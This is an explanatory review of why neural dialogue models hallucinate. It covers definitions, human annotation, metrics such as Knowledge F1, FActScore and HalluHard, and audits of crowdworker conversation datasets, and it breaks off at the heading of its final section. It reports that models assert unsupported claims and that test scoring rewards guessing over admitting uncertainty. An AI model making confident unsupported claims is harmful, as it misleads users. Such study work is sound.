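# Why neural dialogue models make things up: the effects of training data, model design, retrieval and decoding

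## What counts as a hallucination and how a dialogue model writes a reply

A dialogue model is a program that converses in ordinary language. ChatGPT and Claude are dialogue models, as were the smaller research systems before them. Each one runs on a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers (its weights) that developers set by training it on text. The models' replies are nearly always fluent, but some contain specific, confident statements that are false or have no basis in the document the model had to work from. These statements are usually called hallucinations.

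In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular models, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each model gave a different title. One placed the work at Carnegie Mellon University in 2002, another at Harvard in 2005 and the third at MIT in 2007. None had the right title or year.

The term "hallucination" is a loose metaphor, because the model's failure has little in common with human hallucination. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace its use for generated text to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Its meaning changed as researchers applied it to summaries, answers and conversation. Two specialists can now disagree on whether a reply is a hallucination because they disagree about what to check it against.

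### How a model produces a reply

Language models work with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) treats a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, meaning that it assigns a probability to any string of text.

Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of general text, adjusting its weights so that it gives a higher probability to each token that actually comes next. The pretrained model can continue almost any kind of text, such as a recipe, a legal notice or an argument on a forum. Developers then fine-tune it to make it useful in conversation, continuing the same kind of training on a smaller collection of conversations.

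Much of the research concerns knowledge-grounded dialogue, in which the speaker receives a short text, the knowledge snippet, to base each reply on. Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021) followed a typical procedure in *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, GPT-2 and T5, on Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of conversations between pairs of crowdworkers, one of whom (the "wizard") could consult Wikipedia. For each of the 73,571 wizard replies in the training set, the model received the passage the wizard had picked and the conversation so far, with a marker for each speaker, and was trained to produce the wizard's reply.

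Write $x$ for the conversation history, $k$ for the knowledge snippet and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$ for the $n$ tokens of the reply. The probability of the whole reply is a product with one factor per token:

$$p(y \mid x, k) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, k)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens of the reply before position $t$. Suppose a reply has three tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.5, the second 0.4 given the first, and the third 0.9 given the first two. The reply as a whole then has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. Fine-tuning raises such products for the replies in the dataset. In practice it does so by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the factors:

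$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, k)$$

Neither formula has a term for whether $k$ supports $y$, or for whether $y$ is true. If a wizard ignored the passage and chatted about a holiday, the model still lowers its loss by making that reply more probable. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about systems that summarise news articles. Their training rewards matching the reference text word by word, which a model can do well without being faithful to the article.

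A trained model supplies only probabilities, and a separate procedure, decoding, turns them into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, while other methods draw a token at random. Rashkin and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen value, in their case 0.6. If the most probable next tokens have probabilities 0.40, 0.25 and 0.15, the first two add up to 0.65, so the procedure discards the rest, rescales the two to about 0.62 and 0.38, and draws one of them. It appends that token to $y_{<t}$, the model computes new probabilities, and the cycle repeats until the chosen token is one that marks the end of the reply. The snippet affects the reply only through those probabilities, and no step checks the finished text against it.

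In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) used the same method with the same value of 0.6. They asked more directly than any other audit team whether hallucinations come from the datasets or from the models.

Today's assistants are trained further after this, often to reduce hallucinations, but the same formula describes them. *A Factuality and Diversity Reconciled Decoding Method for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* (2024) applies it to large language models by joining an instruction, the earlier turns and the user's latest message into a single $x$. The source $k$ may be a page from a web search, a file from the user, or nothing.

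### Faithfulness and factuality

Faithfulness means that every claim in a reply follows from $k$, the source the model received. Some authors call this attribution or groundedness. Factuality means that the reply's claims are true, whatever the source contains. A reply can have either property without the other.

| | True of the world | False of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Follows from the source | The source: waves suitable for surfing also occur in lakes and rivers. The reply: lakes and rivers are an alternative to ocean waves. | The source: Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London. The reply: Holmes lives in Baker Street. |
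| Does not follow from the source | The source: a plot summary of the film *The Social Network*, with no cast list. The reply: Justin Timberlake is in it. | The source: a news article on Zac Goldsmith's campaign to be mayor of London. The output: a Conservative MP named Zac Goldwin is running. |

The surfing reply comes from *FAITHDIAL* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022), a set of Wizard of Wikipedia conversations that crowdworkers corrected. The Goldwin example is a machine-written summary from the study by Maynez and colleagues. No Conservative MP has that name.

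In their audit, Dziri and colleagues count a claim as hallucinated if it can't be verified from the snippet, "even if it is true in the real world". For example, they count a remark about Timberlake being in *The Social Network* as hallucinated. He does appear in the film, but the person who mentioned him had only the plot summary to go on.

The Holmes passage comes from Liu and colleagues, who discuss a different reply to it, that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. They expect a summarisation researcher to call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, and a question-answering researcher to accept it because it is true. They propose that every study state what it takes as the truth and which source takes precedence when two conflict. A hallucination is then any output with at least one claim that is false by that standard.

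That demand is sensible, but it does not quite cover the audit's definition. Liu and colleagues classify a claim as true, false or unknown, and count only false claims as hallucinations. Judged against the plot summary alone, the claim that Timberlake is in the film is unknown. Counting it as a hallucination would require a rule that anything the snippet omits is false, which is a strange assumption to make about a film's cast.

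Without $k$, a reply can be judged only on factuality, as in most work on general-purpose chatbots. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use "hallucination" to mean a confident, plausible falsehood. The percentage of unsupported replies in a dialogue study therefore measures something different from the percentage of wrong answers in a chatbot test, and comparing the two makes little sense.

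### The formal definition, and the chatbot that loves to surf

The FaithDial paper gives faithfulness an exact form. Let $u_n$ be the utterance at turn $n$ of a conversation and $\mathcal{K}_n$ the knowledge available at that turn. The utterance is faithful if and only if

$$\exists\, \Gamma_n \subseteq \mathcal{K}_n,\ \Gamma_n \neq \emptyset, \ \text{such that}\ \Gamma_n \vDash u_n$$

In words, some non-empty subset of the supplied knowledge entails the utterance. The symbol $\vDash$ means that $u_n$ is true under every interpretation in which all the members of $\Gamma_n$ are true.

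This test does not depend on whether $\mathcal{K}_n$ is true, which is why the Baker Street reply passes. One unsupported clause is enough to make a whole utterance fail, because the utterance is true only if all its parts are. The test also does not measure relevance. A model that answered every question by copying the snippet would be perfectly faithful but useless to talk to, and annotators in both studies by Dziri and colleagues had a separate label, "uncooperative", for such replies.

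Taken literally, the definition is also stricter than its authors want. In one of the original conversations, a person who wants to learn to surf asks whether the wizard surfs. The snippet is an encyclopaedia's description of the sport. The wizard's reply opens with "I absolutely love to surf" and then describes riding the face of a wave. Annotators labelled it a partial hallucination because the description came from the snippet but the enthusiasm did not. In the corrected version, the wizard explains that it is a virtual bot and cannot surf. The snippet does not entail that either, but FaithDial allows it under a separate guideline that the wizard should acknowledge being a bot and admit ignorance when the snippet has no answer.

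Whether "I love to surf" is a hallucination depends on the purpose of the conversation. The audit counts personal opinions, feelings and experiences as hallucinations unless the snippet supports them. Rashkin and colleagues also rule out invented personal traits, such as a love of dogs, because they want a system that informs people rather than just keeping them company.

Factuality metrics tend to exclude such remarks. *VERISCORE* (2024) extracts and checks claims about real-world events and states, and ignores opinions, advice and fiction. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster version, lists personal experiences among the exclusions. By that standard, the surfing remark is not an error. Whether a metric counts these remarks can greatly change the reported hallucination rate, because people often talk about themselves even with a document in front of them, and models learn from what people wrote.

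### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Older papers and many recent ones divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic. Maynez and colleagues drew the distinction in 2020 for one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the article, while an extrinsic one adds material that isn't in it.

The running example is an article about Zac Goldsmith, whose likely main rival for mayor was Labour's Sadiq Khan. One system called Khan a former London mayor. This error is intrinsic because the name and the office both appear in the article but are not connected in that way. Another system called the candidate Nigel Goldsmith, which is extrinsic because "Nigel" appears nowhere in the text. Giving "2016" as the year of the election is also extrinsic, even though it is correct.

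Maynez and colleagues called correct additions like this one factual hallucinations. They were willing to tolerate them because a good summary may draw on background knowledge. But most of the unsupported additions in their study were false. For each of 500 articles, annotators examined four system summaries and one by a journalist, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations they found were erroneous.

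The meanings of the two terms have since changed. Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, call a reply intrinsically hallucinated if it contradicts the conversation or the supplied knowledge, and extrinsically hallucinated if it cannot be verified from either. The article on Goldsmith neither confirms nor denies that Khan was once mayor, so the phrase that was intrinsic in 2020 looks extrinsic under this definition. Kalai and colleagues (2025) changed the terms again, using "intrinsic" for a hallucination that contradicts the user's prompt, as when a model miscounts the Ds in DEEPSEEK, and "extrinsic" for one that contradicts the training data or external reality. An extrinsic hallucination could be true under the earlier definitions, but under this one it is always an error.

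In dialogue, models add information that isn't in their source (extrinsic hallucination) more often than they garble what is there. In *Neural Path Hunter*, Dziri, Madotto and colleagues (2021) had people judge 1,500 replies that GPT-2 produced from a database of linked facts. Most of the hallucinations were extrinsic with every decoding method tested.

### Rival accounts of the cause

Researchers disagree about where the additions come from. In *Hallucinations in LLMs*, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) sort the proposed causes into data, training and inference (when the model produces its reply). They accept that causes from different stages can compound one another.

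One view is that dialogue models make things up because the people who wrote the training replies often strayed from their snippets, and a model fine-tuned on those replies learns to do the same. Kalai and Vempala instead trace falsehoods to the statistics of next-word prediction, which leave even a well-trained model guessing about facts that are rare in its training text. Habits from pretraining may also override the snippet, a possibility the audit raised but did not test. Others suspect likelihood training, which makes a model give probability to noisy examples, and decoding, which makes it build each sentence on the tokens it has already produced. Kalai and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that hallucinations survive later training because most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so developers who choose models by their scores favor models that guess.

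## How unsupported statements are detected and counted

Researchers first counted unsupported statements by having people read each reply next to its source. This is slow, so they have since tried counting the words a reply shares with its source, training classifiers and, most recently, having language models look up each claim. These methods measure slightly different things, and they can give very different hallucination rates for the same replies.

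### Labels from human readers

The 2022 audit of conversation datasets relied on human labels. Its categories come from BEGIN, a benchmark that Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (2021). The auditors, Dziri and colleagues, gave each reply one of five labels:

- **Entailment:** the snippet supports everything the reply conveys.
- **Hallucination:** the snippet does not support the reply's content. Given a snippet about time-travel stories in general, one wizard named a favourite *Harry Potter* book.
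- **Partial hallucination:** the snippet supports some of the content but not all of it.
- **Generic:** the reply conveys no information, as in "Sounds good".
- **Uncooperative:** the snippet supports the reply, but the reply does not fit the conversation. One person who couldn't find a job asked what the wizard did for a living, and received a definition of marketing.

The audit's overall hallucination rate includes both full and partial cases. The published version of BEGIN has only three categories: fully attributable, not attributable and generic. In a pilot, BEGIN tried to separate replies that only added information from those that contradicted the source or went off topic, but the boundaries were hard to define. This difficulty is a reason for caution about studies that report intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations separately.

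The auditors also labelled each reply by what it does in the conversation, using psychologist William Stiles's scheme of speech acts. A disclosure reveals the speaker's opinions, feelings or experiences, and an edification presents objective information. The other labels are advisement, confirmation, question and acknowledgement. A reply can have more than one label. The *Harry Potter* remark, for example, is both a disclosure and an edification. With these labels, the auditors could distinguish invented personal details, such as a hobby, from invented facts.

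Two linguistics students labelled 200 replies from Wizard of Wikipedia, and four crowdworkers labelled another 4,000. The crowdworkers first judged whether a reply contained information that the evidence did not support. If so, they identified the kind of information and judged whether the evidence supported anything else in the reply. If not, they judged whether the reply was faithful or generic and whether it fit the conversation.

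The auditors measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the matches that people would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $P_e$ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the BEGIN categories, the students reached 0.89, and the crowdworkers reached 0.75 in a separate exercise with three workers per reply. Agreement on speech acts was lower, at 0.78 for the students and 0.61 for the crowdworkers.

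Annotators within each of two groups can agree with one another while the groups apply different standards. The students found hallucinations in 62.0% of replies and the crowdworkers in 74.4%. Sampling error on 200 replies is about seven percentage points either way, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes a different test, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A statement s passes if a reader would agree that "According to P, s", where P is the source. In conversation, the reader often has to work out the full statement from context first. Suppose a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system answers "he was 25 years old". The full statement is that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. A passage that gives his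 date of birth (February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968) supports this statement, even though the reader has to calculate his age.

AIS annotators first read the reply and the conversation without the source, and decide whether they understand the reply. They then see the source and judge whether it supports all of the reply. Rashkin and colleagues found it crucial to hide the source at first, because readers who have it can use it to fill the gaps in a vague reply and so overlook the vagueness.

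On Wizard of Wikipedia, agreement among the annotators was 0.79 by Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure. On other datasets, they were more lenient than experts. For example, when a passage mentioned only "mayer" and the reply was about John Mayer, the annotators accepted the match but the experts did not.

The annotators also judged 200 replies written by human wizards. Of the replies they could assess, only 15.6% were attributable, whereas 32.7% of the replies in the audit's sample followed from the snippet. The samples differ because the AIS team took only replies to turns that contained a question mark, to avoid small talk.

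### Word overlap

Human labels are too expensive for comparing dozens of model variants, so developers often count shared words instead. Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, introduced Knowledge F1, which compares a reply with the passage that the human speaker used at the same point in the conversation. Let $|y|$ be the number of words in the reply, $|k|$ the number in the passage and $m$ the number they share. Precision is $m/|y|$, recall is $m/|k|$, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

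$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{|y| + |k|}$$

Researchers usually multiply the result by 100. This invented snippet has 21 words: "The lighthouse on Gull Island opened in 1874, guided ships through the strait for sixty years and is now a museum."

| Reply | Shared words | Knowledge F1 | Does the snippet support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of the snippet | 21 of 21 | 100 | Yes |
| The lighthouse on Gull Island opened in 1874 and is now a museum. | 13 of 13 | 76.5 | Yes |
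| The lighthouse on Gull Island opened in 1847 and is now a museum. | 12 of 13 | 70.6 | No |
| It dates from 1874 and these days it houses exhibits. | 2 of 10 | 12.9 | Yes |

The wrong date lowers the score by six points, while the accurate paraphrase scores more than 60 points below the accurate reply that reuses the snippet's wording. Word order has no effect, so a scrambled copy of the snippet would also score 100.

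Real data show the same bias towards copying. On Wizard of Wikipedia, Shuster and colleagues measured a Knowledge F1 of 100 for a baseline that repeats the passage and 35.9 for the human replies. They report that Knowledge F1 agreed with their human raters' judgements better than ordinary F1, which compares a reply with the one a person wrote. But they had asked the raters whether some of the reply was factually incorrect, so the result is better evidence that Knowledge F1 measures factuality than that it measures faithfulness.

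A second metric, Rare F1, counts only infrequent words, defined as those in the lower half of the dataset's cumulative frequency distribution. A wrong date or name then affects the score more, because words like "the" and "in" no longer count. However, Rare F1 compares the model's reply with the human reply instead of the source passage, so a model can score higher by matching a person's unsupported remark.

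BEGIN tests how well such metrics work. It contains 12,288 replies from four models, each trained on three datasets, and three people labeled each reply. It evaluates word-overlap metrics, metrics that compare meanings through a neural network's representations of the text, and Q², which generates questions from a reply and looks for the answers in the source. On every metric, unsupported replies that copied phrases from the source scored higher on average than supported paraphrases. Only Q² clearly separated supported from unsupported replies when neither copied phrases from the source.

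Supported and unsupported replies also received nearly the same scores when the sources were long. This happened on the film dataset CMU-DoG, whose sources average 215 words, and on TopicalChat, which covers many subjects and whose sources average 271. Sources in Wizard of Wikipedia average only 27 words. Today's assistants often work from documents far longer than those in any of these datasets.

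### Entailment classifiers and trained critics

An entailment classifier comes closer to the formal definition of faithfulness. It takes two texts and predicts whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers train these classifiers on collections of labelled sentence pairs, such as MNLI. To check a reply, they enter the snippet as the first text and the reply as the second.

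Dziri and colleagues found that two classifiers trained on MNLI did badly on BEGIN, with F1 scores of 34.6 and 36.4. (F1 here combines precision and recall in assigning BEGIN's three labels and doesn't measure word overlap.) Training on replies they had deliberately corrupted, for example by swapping names or verbs in the snippet, raised the best score to 45.9. They attribute the poor results to entailment datasets concentrating on direct contradictions, whereas dialogue models also add things that the source neither supports nor contradicts.

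FaithDial, the corrected version of Wizard of Wikipedia, offered better training data. Dziri and colleagues used it to build FaithCritic, a set of 34,000 examples for training a classifier, or critic, to label replies as faithful or hallucinated. The hallucinated examples are about 14,000 replies from the original conversations, and the faithful ones are the corrected replies and the original replies that annotators found faithful.

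A critic trained on this set scored 71.6 on BEGIN without having seen any BEGIN examples. That was 12.8 points higher than a critic trained on DECODE, an earlier dataset about contradictions in conversation, and 10.5 points higher than one trained on MNLI. (The unit is F1 in the paper's abstract but accuracy in its results table.) These scores can't be compared with the 45.9 above, because that classifier chose among three labels and the critics chose between two.

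The critic was much less reliable at measuring progress. It flagged hallucinations in 1.4% of replies from the best model trained on FaithDial, while human readers found them in 19.9%. On the original Wizard of Wikipedia test set, switching a model's training data to FaithDial cut its hallucination rate from 57.9% to 7.7% by the critic's count, but only from 48.0% to 24.2% by the human count. The critic was trained on the same corrected replies as the models it was evaluating, so it may have learned to detect the corrected style, such as reminders that the speaker is a bot, as well as actual support from the snippet.

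### Checking one claim at a time

Modern assistants write long answers, and a single label is too coarse for an answer that makes twenty claims. *FActScore* (2023) therefore splits a text into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checks each against a knowledge source such as Wikipedia. The text's score is the fraction of its atomic facts that the source supports. The lighthouse reply with the wrong date makes two claims, one of them false, so it scores 0.5, whereas under AIS the whole reply fails.

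A model's overall score is the average over the prompts it answers, and it measures only precision. A model can score higher by declining hard prompts or by offering two safe facts where ten would be useful. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, lists three further assumptions: that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source never contradicts itself. The first is the most doubtful, because trained readers often disagree about this.

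The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE) checks claims against Google search results instead of a fixed source. For each claim, a language model writes five search queries in turn, reading the results of each before continuing, and then decides whether the results support the claim. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) point out in *HALLUHARD* that the search service returns only short extracts from each page. In one case, SAFE rejected a correct claim about particle physics because the evidence was in the full text of a review article but not in the extracts.

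Some detectors work without a source to check answers against. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) describes one such measure, semantic entropy, which is high when a model's repeated answers to one question differ in meaning. It misses wrong answers that the model gives every time.

### HalluHard and its judge

Fan and colleagues released HalluHard in February 2026 to test current assistants on long answers in conversation. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Each conversation has three turns. After each of the tested model's first two answers, a second language model reads the conversation and writes a natural follow-up. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources in the text for factual claims.

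Outside programming, an automatic judge checks the answers in four steps:

1. A language model extracts claims that have both a citation and some content attributed to it.
2. The judge searches the web for the cited source, in up to five rounds, and stops when it has enough evidence.
3. It fetches full web pages and PDFs, and selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. It decides whether the cited source exists as described, and whether the source supports the claim.

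A claim counts as hallucinated if it fails either check in the last step. A reference failure is a citation to something that does not exist or that the model describes wrongly. A content-grounding failure is harder to spot. One model cited a real paper on SimpleQA, a factual quiz, for the claim that the quiz covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper exists, but it requires answers that do not change over time. Partial support counts as failure. Admissions of uncertainty do not count as hallucinations, and neither do claims whose sources the judge cannot open. The hallucination rate is

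$$H = \frac{\text{hallucinated claims}}{\text{extracted and verifiable claims}} \times 100\%$$

To test the judge, two postgraduates spent about ten hours checking some 120 claims from ten answers about research papers.

| Comparison | Agreement on references | Agreement on content |
|---|---|---|
| The two annotators with each other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the annotators | 97.0% | 87.9% |
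| An OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |

The judge comes fairly close to human agreement on content. But with 120 claims, the margin of error on 87.9% is about six points, and probably more because the claims come from only ten answers, so the judge's lead over the OpenAI model could be due to chance. Unlike kappa, the percentages also don't correct for agreement by chance. If two judges each flagged 80% of claims at random, they would agree 68% of the time.

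In a second check, one person reviewed 100 of the judge's decisions on legal claims and agreed with 94% on references and 86% on content. Most disagreements over content were about strictness. The judge once rejected a paraphrase of a psychology book because the book did not contain the exact teaching prompts in the claim, although the idea was the author's. In a legal case, it was too lenient and accepted a general rule about puns in trademarks that the court had never stated.

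### How far model judges agree with people

Other recent studies suggest that how well model judges perform depends a good deal on the type of question. They do very well when there is a short correct answer. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), GPT-5-mini's verdicts matched human labels on 99% of the factual answers checked. In the one mismatch, it classed a wrong, off-topic answer containing the words "I don't know" as a refusal.

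Judging whether a document supports a claim is more open to disagreement. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three model judges with two annotators, who each checked a separate sample of about 100 claims. The judges agreed with the first annotator on 90.1% to 95.0% of claims and with the second on 80.4% to 90.2%. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the second annotator had accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement.

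Sometimes the human labels are wrong. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), people re-examined summaries on which model judges had disagreed with a dataset's original labels. They judged that the summary contained a hallucination in 83% of disputes on one dataset and 73% on another, and the models' measured accuracy rose when the new labels replaced the old. But the reviewers tended to reach that verdict at any hint of inconsistency, so the new labels may be stricter as well as more careful.

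There is less evidence from multi-turn conversation. *Ask or Answer* (2026) compared a model judge with three doctoral students on conversations about health misinformation. The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.57 with the students', or 0.72 when only the ranking of the replies counted. The judge and the students agreed least on how well a reply was grounded in the user's own situation, as did the students among themselves. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of assistants that use software tools, kappa between judge and humans was 0.68 for whether the assistant had completed the task and 0.53 for the quality of the dialogue. Neither study asked the judge to find unsupported claims, so HalluHard's small check is more direct evidence of how well a judge can do that.

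### How the counting changes the rate

Even with a perfect judge, researchers would still have to make several choices, including what counts as an error. About half of the hallucinations in the audit's Wizard of Wikipedia sample were disclosures, which most factuality metrics would not count. Under HalluHard's rules, however, even a true claim can count as hallucinated if the model gives the wrong page range for its source.

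The measured rate also depends on whether a study counts claims or whole answers. Suppose that each answer contains ten claims and that one claim in ten is false. The rate per claim is 10%, but if the errors fall independently, $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%, of answers contain at least one false claim. HalluHard counts claims in law, research and medicine, but whole answers in programming, where one invented package or function is enough to fail an answer. Its overall average, about 30% for the best system in the original study, combines the two kinds of rate.

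The error rate also depends on how refusals are counted. If a model gets four questions right, gets three wrong and declines three, its error rate is 30% of all questions, 43% of the questions it attempted, or 50% of those it did not get right. All three figures are reasonable to report, but some will improve much faster than others if the model learns to decline more often.

The selection of claims can also hide errors. HalluHard's judge extracts only claims with a citation, so a false statement without one goes unchecked. To keep costs down, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the 250 opening questions in each non-programming field and drew five claims at random from each answer. They argue that checking a fixed number of claims makes models more comparable, since a model could otherwise lower its hallucination rate by making fewer, less informative claims. This only partly solves the problem,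 because a model that makes five safe claims will still have a lower rate than one that makes the same five and adds fifteen riskier ones, even if most of the additions are correct and useful.

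## The view that conversation datasets teach models to make things up

The simplest explanation for why a dialogue model generates a claim like "I love to surf" is that people wrote similar things in its training conversations. Fine-tuning trains the model to imitate those replies, whether or not they are supported. If 62% of them contain unsupported material, a model that imitated them perfectly would also produce unsupported replies 62% of the time.

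*Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018) includes an early, direct example of this imitation, a model that could not compose sentences and could only pick its replies from those in the training set. In a conversation about e-books, it replied that it had a Kindle, and in its next reply that it had outgrown a Nook, a rival e-reader. Both remarks must have come from crowdworkers, who may well have owned the devices, but the remarks became fabrications when the model repeated them.

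### How crowdworkers wrote the conversations

The three datasets in the 2022 audit consist of conversations between pairs of crowdworkers. Each task gave the workers some reason to depart from the text they were shown.

Wizard of Wikipedia has 22,311 conversations on 1,365 topics, which Dinan and colleagues derived from statements of personal interest such as "I recently got a cat". One worker played a curious apprentice and the other a knowledgeable wizard. Before each reply, the wizard saw about 61 sentences from Wikipedia articles related to the latest messages and the original topic. The wizard clicked on the most relevant sentence, or on "no sentence used" (6.2% of the time), and then typed a reply. Dinan and colleagues told wizards not to parrot the text and to present it in a fun and engaging way.

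Adding something personal is an easy way to be engaging without copying, and the apprentices often invited this. In one conversation, an apprentice who worked as a lifeguard asked how the wizard knew so much about the job, a question no encyclopaedia article could have answered. The wizard replied that they had spent time around beaches and had always admired lifeguards.

Dinan and colleagues also had people chat with either a human or a model and rate the conversation from 1 to 5. On topics from the training set, human partners averaged 4.13, and the best model that composed its own replies averaged 2.92. The humans' word overlap with the Wikipedia article on the topic was 11.1, compared with 30.0 for the model. The model's clumsy sentences probably explain much of the gap in ratings, but people clearly didn't need to stick closely to Wikipedia to be rated highly.

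Zhou, Prabhumoye and Black (2018), in *A Dataset for Document Grounded Conversations*, describe CMU-DoG, a set of 4,112 conversations about 30 films, each between two workers. They divided each film's Wikipedia article into four parts, one with basic information such as the cast and reviews, and three with scenes from the plot. A new part appeared every few turns. In about half the conversations, only one worker had the article and had to persuade the other to watch the film or avoid it. In the rest, both workers had it and had to imagine that they had just seen the film and show whether they liked it.

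The CMU-DoG instructions also banned workers from using personal knowledge that was not in the document. Workers who had to give an opinion could hardly obey this rule, because the document did not contain their opinions. In a conversation about *The Shape of Water*, for example, one worker called Guillermo del Toro a favourite director and remarked on the violence in all of his films.

*Topical-Chat* (Gopalakrishnan, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2023) describes TopicalChat, a 2019 dataset of about 11,000 conversations on eight broad topics, such as fashion and politics. Workers received reading sets made up of *Washington Post* articles, Wikipedia introductions and fun facts from Reddit. The two workers in a pair had either identical sets or partly different ones. They had to keep a "naturally coherent and engaging" conversation going for at least 20 turns, and exceptionally good conversations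 earned a bonus. For each message, workers recorded which part of the reading set they had used. They could also choose "Personal Knowledge", so the rules allowed messages that didn't draw on the reading set.

None of the three teams compared different instructions, so the effect of asking people to be engaging is a guess, though a plausible one. Dziri and colleagues make a similar guess in the audit, suggesting that workers had little incentive to stay faithful to the text.

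### What the auditors found in the datasets

Dziri and colleagues had their two linguistics students label 200 human replies from each dataset.

| Share of replies | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly unsupported | 19.7% | 61.4% | 46.8% |
| Partly unsupported | 42.3% | 5.1% | 17.1% |
| **Wholly or partly unsupported** | **62.0%** | **66.5%** | **63.9%** |
| Supported and cooperative | 24.1% | 16.2% | 22.9% |
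| Supported but uncooperative | 8.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| Generic | 5.3% | 13.2% | 12.7% |

The crowdworkers' rate for Wizard of Wikipedia was higher still, at 74.4%.

The totals are similar, but a model would learn different habits from each dataset. Most unsupported replies in Wizard of Wikipedia mix information from the snippet with material the wizard added. In CMU-DoG, more than 90% of the unsupported replies contain nothing from the document, despite the ban on outside knowledge. One reason may be that wizards had to click on a sentence before each reply, while CMU-DoG's workers only had to have a document in view. The auditors excluded replies for which the wizard had chosen "no sentence used", so even wizards who had just picked a source usually went beyond it.

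Disclosures appeared in 50.9% of the unsupported replies in Wizard of Wikipedia, 56.2% in CMU-DoG and 61.5% in TopicalChat. In one TopicalChat reply, for instance, a worker who had a list of facts about Google complained about how intrusive its services are.

Even if the auditors had excused every unsupported reply that contained a disclosure, between 25% and 30% of all replies would still have counted as unsupported. Some of these replies add facts from memory, and others ask questions or agree with claims that the snippet does not support.

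The audit counts a fact as unsupported unless it appears in the one sentence the wizard clicked on, even if the wizard read it in another of the roughly 61 sentences shown. TopicalChat has a related problem. According to *Policy-Driven Neural Response Generation for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Systems* (2020), the dataset does not link individual sentences to individual messages, so researchers have had to match them automatically. These points matter more for judging the crowdworkers than for understanding what a model learns, because a model trained on the clicked sentence never sees the other 60 and has nothing in its input to support the extra fact.

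### Rewriting the conversations

To show that unsupported replies in the data cause unsupported replies from models, researchers need to change the data and retrain the models, not just audit the data. Dziri and colleagues did this in the FaithDial study, in which ten trained crowdworkers rewrote part of Wizard of Wikipedia.

The editors replaced unsupported material with information from the snippet, in their own words. If the snippet did not answer a question, the wizard had to admit not knowing the answer and offer something relevant from the snippet. Editors also added content to generic replies and made uncooperative ones fit the conversation. If an edit meant the other person's next message no longer made sense, they rewrote that message too.

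The conversation about surfing shows how far the changes could reach. In the original, the wizard claims to love surfing, so the other person asks where the wizard likes to go. According to the next snippet, waves suitable for surfing occur mainly in the ocean but also in lakes and rivers. The wizard answers by describing a hidden cove nearby with great waves, and adds that such waves are found mainly in the Pacific, which is not in the snippet.

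In the edited version, the wizard is a bot that cannot surf, so there is no reason to ask about its favourite spot. The editor removed the unsupported claims and replaced the question that had prompted one of them with a question about waves outside the ocean. The snippet contains an answer to the new question, and the wizard suggests lakes and rivers.

FaithDial has 5,649 conversations. The editors changed 84.7% of the wizards' replies and 28.1% of the other speakers' messages. Three new workers then judged 500 edited replies and found 94.4% of them faithful. The editors had labeled 20.9% of the replies in the original conversations as faithful.

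Editing also made faithful replies more varied. In the original conversations, 98.9% of faithful replies were plain statements of information, so a model trained on those conversations would get most of its examples of warmth and curiosity from replies that strayed from the snippet. After editing, many of FaithDial's faithful replies also ask a follow-up question, respond to the last message or express an opinion that the snippet supports.

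### Models trained on the rewritten replies

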